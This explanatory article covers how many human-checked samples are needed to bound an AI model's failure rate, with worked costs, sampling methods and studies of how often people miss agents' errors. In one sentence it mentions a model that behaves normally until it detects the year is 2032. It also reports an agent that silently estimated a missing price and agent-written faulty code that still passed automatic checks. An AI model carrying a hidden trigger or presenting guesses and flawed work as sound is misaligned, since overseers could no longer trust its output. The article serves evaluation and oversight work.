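# How Many Human-Verified Examples Buy How Much Assurance About Model Behaviour

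## What does a human check of a model's output tell us?

In a human check, a qualified person reads an AI model's output and marks it acceptable or a failure. Depending on the use, a failure may be a wrong drug dose, a security hole in a program, or usable instructions for making a poison. Judgements about single outputs underlie much larger claims. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these as their main evidence.

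Language models produce so much output that people qualified to judge it read almost none of it. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had more than one billion active users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands.

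In a smaller, invented case, a model answers one million requests a day, and an expert needs half an hour to check one answer, at a cost of $50. Checking a full day's output would take 500,000 expert-hours and $50 million, so the company has to rely on a sample.

### From a few outputs to all of them

A human-verified example is one output that a qualified person has checked and graded, and a clean check is a check that finds no failure. By itself, a clean check applies only to the answer checked. A set of clean checks can support a claim about answers nobody read only if the checked answers were selected at random.

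If a model fails on one answer in ten, an expert who checks 30 answers drawn at random has only about a 4% chance of finding no failures. Thirty clean checks are therefore evidence against a failure rate that high, even if the expert knows nothing about how the model works, provided the answers were chosen at random. If the expert had read the 30 shortest answers, or 30 that customers had praised, a much worse model could easily have passed. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, make this point about software that flags likely errors in a dataset. Such software helps people find and fix errors, but a sample chosen that way can give a biased error rate, and they still consider random sampling the best way to measure that rate.

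Any such claim is about a population, the full set of outputs it covers, which people often leave unstated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The wider claim is more uncertain because chance also decided which questions went into the test. For the company in the example, the population is everything the model would produce in response to the mix of requests it receives in real use (the deployment distribution). A sample from a different mix supports a claim about that mix instead, a problem discussed in a later section.

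It also matters whether we count prompts or responses, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts, or about 1.2%, had at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card does not give the number of such responses among the 1,640, so nobody can work out how often users would receive one.

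The failure rate is the share of outputs in the population that show the unwanted behaviour. The tolerance is the highest failure rate that the person relying on the model will accept. It depends on how much harm a failure does and to whom, so no statistical method can determine it.

A sample can provide an upper bound on the failure rate, a figure that the true rate probably does not exceed, but it almost never reveals the exact rate. The confidence level defines "probably" precisely. If many teams each drew a fresh random sample from the same population and computed a 95% upper bound, at least 95% of them would get a figure at or above the true rate. The rest would get a figure that was too low and could not detect the error from their own data.

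For the company, 3,000 checks without a failure support a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. (Kaur puts the exact requirement at 2,995; the next section derives it.) The checks cost $150,000 and take 1,500 expert-hours, about nine months of full-time work for one person. Even then, the company cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which at a million requests a day is 1,000 failures a day.

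It also shouldn't conclude that there are 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, because the bound is only the highest rate that the evidence doesn't rule out. The same problem arises in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a trial records no case of some side effect, specialists use the number of patients studied to put an upper limit on its frequency. Using that limit as the side effect's frequency can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is.

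### Estimating, certifying and finding

People check outputs for different reasons, and the reason largely settles how many checks they need.

One goal is to estimate the failure rate. The estimate has a margin of error, which is wide when the sample is small. Klie and colleagues calculate that when the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of roughly 5% plus or minus 4 points at 95% confidence, and doubling the sample narrows the margin only to 2.75 points. Low rates require larger samples because the margin has to be small compared with the rate. If the company's model failed 0.1% of the time, estimating that rate to within 0.05 points would take roughly 15,000 checks, or $750,000.

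A buyer or a regulator often needs to know only whether the failure rate is below a limit, which usually takes less checking than estimating the rate itself. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the certification of language models this way, testing whether the true failure rate exceeds a threshold the user has chosen. The test limits the risk of certifying an unreliable model, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says the model is good enough.

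Manufacturers have long inspected deliveries on the same principle, called acceptance sampling. Klie and colleagues applied it to datasets that people had labelled by hand, where the arithmetic is the same as for model outputs, and found that it needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate. In the version that needed the fewest checks, the inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the answer is clear. They tried it on a language dataset in which 6.4% of sentences contained an error, with 1% as the acceptable rate and 3% as the unacceptable one. The inspector could stop after 92 sentences on average, while estimating the rate would take at least 803. The average rose to 462 on a set of film reviews whose 2% error rate fell between the two limits. This method tells the inspector whether to accept the dataset but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its error rate. These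 plans also allowed a 10% chance of passing a batch at the unacceptable rate, which is looser than the 95% standard used for the company.

Another goal of checking is to find at least one failure. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from a US national laboratory, considers a building that may be contaminated. It calculates how many randomly placed samples would give a 95% chance of hitting contamination if 1% of the surface were contaminated. If that many samples all come back clean, the inspector can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the surface is acceptable. Both results assume that the test always detects contamination it touches, but human checkers of AI outputs do miss things, as a later section discusses.

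So checking 3,000 random answers gives the company a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers, and if all 3,000 are clean, the company gets the 0.1% bound. Someone who only wants to find failures, rather than prove a bound, can go straight to the answers that look suspicious, and any failure they find still counts. But if they find none, they cannot use the simple bound for random samples.

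The search for kinds of failure can also start with a small sample. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise developers to begin with about 100 varied traces, each the full record of one user session, and to continue until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. This is sensible advice for learning what goes wrong, but 100 traces are weak evidence that nothing else does. A random sample of that size would miss a problem affecting 1% of sessions more than a third of the time.

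### Average-case and worst-case claims

A failure rate is an average over the population, so it can hide a much higher rate on one kind of request. The 1,000 daily failures that the company cannot rule out might be scattered among requests of every kind, or they might all be on questions about the dose of a particular medicine for infants. If those questions made up one request in a thousand, the overall failure rate would be 0.1% in both cases, but in the second case the rate for parents asking about that medicine would be 100%.

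*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. The high-risk error rate averaged 12.0% per question when the models answered without any supplied evidence, and 2.6% when they were given clean evidence. But the errors clustered on a small set of questions, and on the worst of these, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over all six ways of running the models.

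A worst-case claim concerns the most dangerous request instead of the typical one. In its strongest form, it holds that no request, however unusual, will produce the failure. Jones and colleagues make the distinction measurable by defining a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest such probability among the queries the model will face. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

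The same distinction applies to how many answers a test should take per request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises safety tests that take only one, because a request that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on another try. The criticism is sound for claims about particular requests. For an average over traffic, one answer to each randomly chosen request is a fair sample, since users also normally receive one answer per request.

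The claim someone needs depends on how much damage one failure can do. If the model drafts refund emails, mistakes can be fixed and their costs add up, so an average is the right thing to bound. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* covers the opposite case, behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant proposing a design for a doomsday device. If that behaviour is rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain an instance. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, adds that such failures can become much more likely when conditions change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of checks that find no failure can prove that a model never does something, although one observed failure disproves it.

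### Why volume matters

A busier service needs hardly any more checks than a quieter one to detect a given failure rate. Under PNNL's formula, a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of items takes 258 random checks if there are 1,000 items, 294 if there are 10,000, and 299 if there are a million or more. Klie and colleagues likewise found that increasing the batch size beyond 1,000 changed their sample sizes only slightly. Each random draw from a large population carries the same information about the failure rate, however many items remain unchecked. The company's 3,000 clean checks would therefore support the same 0.1% bound if it had a thousand times as many customers.

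The failure rate a company can tolerate depends on its volume of requests, because the harm depends on the number of failures, which is the rate multiplied by the volume. If the company will accept at most *k* failures a day on average from *V* requests a day, it can tolerate a rate of *k*/*V* and needs about 3*V*/*k* checks that find no failures. For the same *k*, a higher volume lowers the tolerable rate and so requires a larger sample.

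| Requests a day | Failures a day at a 0.1% rate | Tolerance for one failure a day | Clean checks needed, about | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $15 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $150 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $150 billion |

A bound tight enough for a firm with a thousand requests a day is therefore a thousand times too loose for the company in the example. To show that its model fails no more than once a day on average, the company would need about three million checks that find no failures. These would take 1.5 million expert-hours, or a year's work for 750 people.

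Three million checks is also three times the number of answers the model gives in a day. The company can need more checks than a day has answers because it wants to know about future days. It could count Tuesday's failures exactly by reading all of Tuesday's answers, which would cost $50 million. For future days, though, those answers are only a sample of one million, and even if none of them failed, the 95% upper bound would be about three failures a day.

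## How many clean checks does a given bound on failures require?

Suppose the company's model fails on a share *p* of its answers. An answer drawn at random is then acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all turn out acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, a thousand checks have a 37% chance of finding nothing. To rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence, the company needs enough checks that a model failing that often would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time:

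(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of that fraction is about −3, and the bottom is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the company needs about 3/*p* checks. Equivalently, *n* clean checks support an upper bound of about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean checks needed | Expert-hours | Cost at $50 each |
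|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 | $1,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 | $14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 | $149,750 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 14,978 | $1.5 million |

Cutting the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many clean checks. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many again, because it replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6. A 0.1% bound then requires 4,603 clean checks instead of 2,995.

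*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean result. The 100 traces that Husain and Shankar suggest for a first review would support a bound of only about 3%, even if they were a random sample and all of them were clean.

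*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same derivation to put an upper bound on how often software for spotting AI-written text flags human writing, and also arrives at 2,995 documents. It adds that the bound is not a probability statement about the true rate and doesn't predict that the next audit will be clean. To get a probability, the company would need a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before any checking. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 2,995 clean checks make it 95% probable that the rate is below 0.1%. That nearly matches the rule of three, but a different prior could give a different figure.

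### When a check finds a failure

If one of the 2,995 answers is a failure, the rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning still gives a bound. Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. The upper bound after *k* failures is the failure rate at which a sample of *n* answers would contain *k* or fewer failures only 5% of the time. This bound is about 4.7/*n* for one failure, 6.3/*n* for two and 7.8/*n* for three.

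One failure in 2,995 checks raises the company's bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. To keep the bound at 0.1%, the company would have had to plan for 4,742 checks if it allowed one failure, 6,294 if it allowed two, or 7,752 if it allowed three. These plans would have cost from $237,000 to $388,000.

Standard software often reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits the 5% error allowance between the lower and upper ends. After a clean sample, its upper end is about 3.7/*n*, so 3,000 clean checks would give 0.12% instead of the 0.1% from a one-sided bound. Anyone comparing two companies' reports needs to know which kind of interval each report uses.

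The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. Klie and colleagues recommend it anyway, because they would rather check slightly too many items than too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower. The exact interval seems better for a safety bound, because its guarantee holds whatever the true failure rate is.

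### Bounding a rate and measuring it

Measuring a failure rate to within a small fixed margin costs far more. Under Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, the chance that the average of any *n* independent scores between 0 and 1 lies more than *m* from the true mean is at most 2exp(−2*nm*²). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the company would need about 18,400 checks, costing about $920,000.

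The normal approximation assumes the average follows a bell curve, and gives a margin of 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a failure rate of 50%, where the margin is widest, a margin of one percentage point requires about 9,600 checks. Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly twice as many because it holds for every sample size and every pattern of scores.

Both figures grow as 1/*m*². Chance errors partly cancel, so the error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks, and halving the margin takes four times as many. With a clean sample, the company needs only enough checks that a model whose failure rate is at the limit would fail about three times on average, so halving the limit doubles the number of checks.

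The contrast is smaller if the margin shrinks along with the rate. A pass-or-fail check has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is nearly *p* when failures are rare, so the normal formula becomes *n* ≈ 3.84*p*/*m*². If the margin is half the rate, the company needs about 15/*p* checks. That is five times as many as a clean bound requires, but both counts are proportional to 1/*p*. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting margins relative to the rate in this way.

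The bounds of Bernstein and Bennett cover common and rare failures in one formula. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give Bennett's version. With confidence 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

√(2*V* ln(1/δ)/*n*) + ln(1/δ)/(3*n*)

where *V* is the variance of a single score. When failures are common, the square-root term dominates and the error shrinks as 1/√*n*. When they are very rare, *V* is close to zero and the error shrinks as 1/*n*, as in the rule of three.

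Nobody knows *V* in advance, so Maurer and Pontil proved a version that uses the sample variance instead but has larger constants. After a clean sample that variance is zero, and the bound is about 8.6/*n*. The company would then need about 8,600 clean checks to certify a 0.1% limit, compared with 1.5 million under Hoeffding's inequality and 2,995 with the exact Clopper-Pearson calculation. The exact calculation is clearly best for pass-or-fail checks, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes. A Bernstein bound is useful when experts give graded scores, such as 0.3 for a minor error.

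Comparing two models also takes more checks than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Bounding a single model's rate at 1% takes 299 clean checks.

### Where the normal approximation fails

When a sample contains no failures, the normal formula gives a margin of error of zero. The estimate of *p* is zero, so 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) is also zero, and ten clean checks would seem to prove that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found some error bars with no width and others that ran past 0% or 100% on real tests, including a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

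They then simulated tests whose true accuracy rates they knew. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, normal intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated confidence even on small datasets.

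Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But thousands may be too few when failures are rare, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on how many failures the sample contains. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 contains three failures on average, and a nominal 95% interval includes the true rate only about 80% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss lie below the true rate, which is dangerous because they understate how often the model fails.

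### Many behaviours at once

Companies usually worry about more than one kind of failure. Suppose a company's experts check every answer for 20 kinds, and the company reports a separate 95% bound for each. Each bound can have a 5% chance of being too low. If the bounds' errors were independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 64%.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% among the 20 bounds, leaving 0.25% for each. The number of clean checks required becomes ln(20/0.05)/*p*, or about 6/*p*, so a 0.1% bound on all 20 behaviours takes 5,989 checks. Bounding 20 behaviours therefore takes twice as many checks as bounding one, and bounding 100 takes about two and a half times as many. Maurer and Pontil derive the same logarithmic growth for the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds. This slow growth in effort depends on one expert checking each answer for all 20 behaviours in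 the same half-hour. If some behaviours need a different specialist, the expert time required rises faster.

Bounds for separate groups of requests, however, each need their own sample. When drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to age and sex subgroups, *n* is the number of patients in the subgroup. If questions about children's medicines make up 5% of the company's traffic, a random sample of 3,000 answers contains about 150 of them. Even if all 150 are clean, the bound for those questions is 2%.

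The correction can remove a large share of apparent findings. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested whether asking a chatbot for one style also changes another, in 16 batches of 156 tests each. Without correction, 1,798 effects were statistically significant. Bonferroni's method left 1,347. Holm's method, which starts from the strongest result and relaxes the threshold after each one that passes, left 1,400. One request for professional replies appeared to make a model less friendly, with a p-value of 0.0025 (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no effect). Bonferroni's correction raised that p-value to 0.39.

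### Checks that repeat one another

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ also assumes the checks are independent. A tester who writes 300 templates and ten variants of each has 3,000 prompts, but a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the other nine safely too. Repeated answers to one prompt are correlated in the same way.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters of related items. If each cluster has *m* items, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Error bars widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5, an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), makes them about 22.5% wider.

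Design effects vary widely in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models, five times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule were almost uniform, with a correlation near 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the test was worth about 130 independent questions and its margin of error widened from 1.2 points to 7.5.

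*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared error bars with and without a clustering correction on Anthropic's models. The correction tripled the error bars on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled them on MGSM, which poses each maths problem in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Prompts almost never recurred, and the correction made practically no difference.

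The company can get the same benefit by drawing single answers at random from the day's million, since 3,000 draws will rarely include two from one conversation. If it instead checks ten answers from each conversation and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a 0.1% bound requires 1.9 times as many clean checks, about 5,700 instead of 2,995.

That multiplication is only a shortcut. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from one conversation to the next. With the same correlation, this model requires about 4,300 clean checks. The two figures differ because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a measured example of the same problem, in which 1,000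 rows from one set of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median score and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

An expert's time is better used checking answers to new questions than repeated answers to the same ones. In a worked example of Miller's, getting a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of different questions would halve it. No number of repeats in that example can cut the variance by more than two-thirds.

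### Stopping when the results look good

Evaluators routinely stop early because the budget runs out or they have seen interim results (*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, 2026). However, ordinary bounds are valid only if the evaluator fixed the sample size beforehand.

Suppose the company plans 2,995 checks and finds one failure. It extends the sample to 4,742, the size that allows for one failure. If it finds another, it extends to 6,294. Each step looks legitimate by itself, but a model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has three chances to pass. This raises its probability of passing from 5% to 9.4%, and further extensions would raise it again.

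Anytime-valid tests solve this problem, because their error guarantee holds even if the evaluator looks at the results after every check and stops at any point. One such test works as a bet. The company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that its model's failure rate is below 0.1%, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%. If the rate is actually 0.1% or more, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach $20, the company can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

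The company must choose its bets before it sees the results. Suppose it bets on a true failure rate of 0.01%. Each clean check then multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. A run with no failures reaches $20 after 3,327 checks, 11% more than the 2,995 of the fixed plan. Each failure adds about 2,560 clean checks to the number needed but doesn't end the test.

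The same theory provides confidence sequences, which are intervals that the evaluator can update after every check. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a 95% confidence sequence as one that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. An ordinary interval carries that guarantee only at a single, preset sample size. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues constructed versions that narrow towards zero width as data accumulate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and *CELEUS* (2026) apply the method to language-model tests, so an evaluator can stop once the estimate is accurate enough.

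Sequential tests still need independent evidence. If checks are clustered by conversation, the company should place one bet per conversation instead of one per answer. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) derives tests and confidence sequences for clustered data.

### Acceptance sampling

A rule that allows no failures often rejects models that are within the company's tolerance. A model that fails on 0.05% of answers, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 checks without a failure. Even a model that fails on 0.01% of answers would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

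Acceptance sampling, the factory method described earlier, controls both this risk and the risk of passing a bad model. The inspector chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the chance of a wrong decision at each. The simplest plan is then a sample size and a maximum number of failures. In one example from Klie and colleagues, the inspector reads 428 of 1,000 items and accepts the batch if no more than eight contain errors. In a double plan, the inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. In a sequential plan, the inspector checks items one at a time and applies Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well the acceptable and unacceptable rates explain the results so far. The company's bet is a one-sided form of this test.

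The saving of up to 50% that Klie and colleagues found depends on the type of plan and on how clear-cut the case is. Their language dataset had an error rate far above the limit. A single sample took 585 checks there, compared with an average of 361 for a double plan that stopped as soon as the outcome was certain and 92 for the sequential plan.

A sequential plan without a cap can require more checks than a single sample when a batch is borderline. The film reviews had an error rate of 2.01%, and one trial set the acceptable rate at 2% and the unacceptable rate at 5%. The uncapped plan averaged 620 checks, about twice the 305 in a single sample. A plan that stopped at the single-sample size, with its decision limits adjusted to match, averaged 155.

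If the company plans 7,752 checks and allows up to three failures, a model at the 0.1% limit still has only a 5% chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 0.01% passes about 99% of the time, up from 74%, but the cost rises from $150,000 to $388,000. With the sequential bet, that model would pass after about 4,470 checks on average, at a cost of $224,000. If the true rate is 0.05%, however, the stake will usually shrink, because a failure occurs about once in 2,000 checks and wipes out the gains from about 2,560 clean ones. The company could then keep checking indefinitely without certifying a model that is within the limit, so it should set a maximum number of checks before it starts.

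## What happens when the human checkers make mistakes?

The sample sizes so far assume that an expert always recognises a bad answer and never marks down a good one. Real checkers do both. Their detection rate, *d*, is the share of true failures that they mark as failures. Their false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable answers that they wrongly mark as failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the share of answers that the checkers flag is

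*q* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the failures they catch, and the second counts the good answers they flag by mistake. Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

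But the estimate's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because only 32 people in the validation study were uninfected. The usual confidence intervals can hide this problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* explains that most of them treat the test's error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for uncertainty in those rates but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

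### Missed failures

Suppose the company's experts catch 70% of failures and raise no false alarms. Each random check then finds a failure with probability 0.7*p*, so 2,995 clean checks support an upper bound of 0.14% instead of 0.1%. Restoring the 0.1% bound takes about 4,280 clean checks, which adds $64,000 to the cost.

The company can estimate the detection rate by planting answers it knows are bad, but this estimate is uncertain too. If the experts catch 70 of 100 planted failures, their true detection rate could be as low as 60%. If the company allows a 2.5% chance of error for the detection rate and another 2.5% for the main sample, it would need about 6,150 clean checks.

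The planted failures also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people searching images for a target become more reluctant to report one when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large increase in reluctance, with no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The increase was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

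Reading a long answer differs from searching an image, and the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Still, a detection rate measured on a batch where half the answers are bad is probably too high. The company would get a more realistic rate by mixing its 100 planted failures into the 6,150 real answers, where they would make up less than 2% of what the checkers read.

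### False alarms

If the experts wrongly flag 1% of good answers, a sample of 3,000 yields about 30 false alarms. A model with a 0.1% failure rate adds only three true failures, and the experts would catch about two of them. The number of false alarms varies by five or six from one sample to the next, so the total number of flags barely distinguishes this model from a perfect one. If the experts flagged only 25 answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the failure rate would be an impossible −0.24%.

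Certifying the 0.1% limit from the number of flags alone would take about 60,000 checks, or $3 million. Even then, a perfect model would have only a 50% chance of passing, and the company would need to know the false-alarm rate exactly.

Having a second expert review the 32 or so flagged answers is far cheaper, at about $1,600. Vets use the same approach to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection. In a review of the statistical methods used for this, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that these programmes usually assume no false alarms, because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Without that follow-up, the assumption may be unreasonable.

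*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* shows how test errors can increase the sample size needed. Its example uses a test for cysticercosis, a tapeworm disease, that detects 94% of cases and gives false alarms for 2% of healthy people. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected, inspectors who test 500 people can allow at most eight positives. Because of false alarms, a region with no disease would pass only 33% of the time. Testing 7,500 people would raise that to 99.9%.

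A second reviewer can also dismiss a real failure. If each expert independently recognises 70% of failures, the two stages together catch only 49%, and the company needs about 6,100 clean checks. The second reviewer should therefore have more time than the first, and should keep a flag unless there is a clear reason to dismiss it.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

A detection rate of 70% may be optimistic for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as finding information across several websites. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

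In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

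For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. Judging by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. They found errors faster with the new one, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

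In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the automatic checks provided. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. The rate was 17% among beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Successful participants spent nearly twice as long on the task, although some of that time presumably went on fixing the defect.

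The company would need about 5,500 clean checks for its 0.1% bound at a detection rate of 54%, or about 7,600 at 39%. Its experts may do better than these participants because they have half an hour per answer, while the participants typically spent a few minutes on each task.

The average can also be misleading, because some failures are much harder to spot than others. Detection rates in the programming study ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If all the company's failures were of a kind that its experts caught 8% of the time, 2,995 clean checks would support a bound no tighter than 1.25% on the failure rate. Planted failures therefore need to be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for kinds of failure that nobody has noticed yet.

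### When a second opinion helps

Asking several people to check the same answer helps if their mistakes are independent, such as lapses of attention. Two experts who each catch 70% of failures would both miss a given failure 9% of the time, and three would all miss it less than 3% of the time.

Having two experts check every answer is a poor use of money for bounding a failure rate, though. The company would need about 3,290 answers, and so 6,580 checks, compared with 4,280 checks if one expert read each answer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that having people rate each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than having them rate half as many documents twice.

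Adding more experts doesn't help with a mistake that all of them make. Suppose 30% of the model's failures involve a drug interaction that none of the company's experts knows about, and they catch all the others. A single expert would catch 70% of the failures, and so would a panel of ten. The experts would also agree with one another perfectly, which the company could easily mistake for accuracy. To discover the gap, the company would need a reliable source outside the panel, such as a specialist in drug interactions.

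Experts can also pick up the same error from the material they are given. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's suggestions while answering questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. If every checker sees the same misleading suggestion, their verdicts are no longer independent. Having checkers record their verdicts before they see the suggestion would avoid this.

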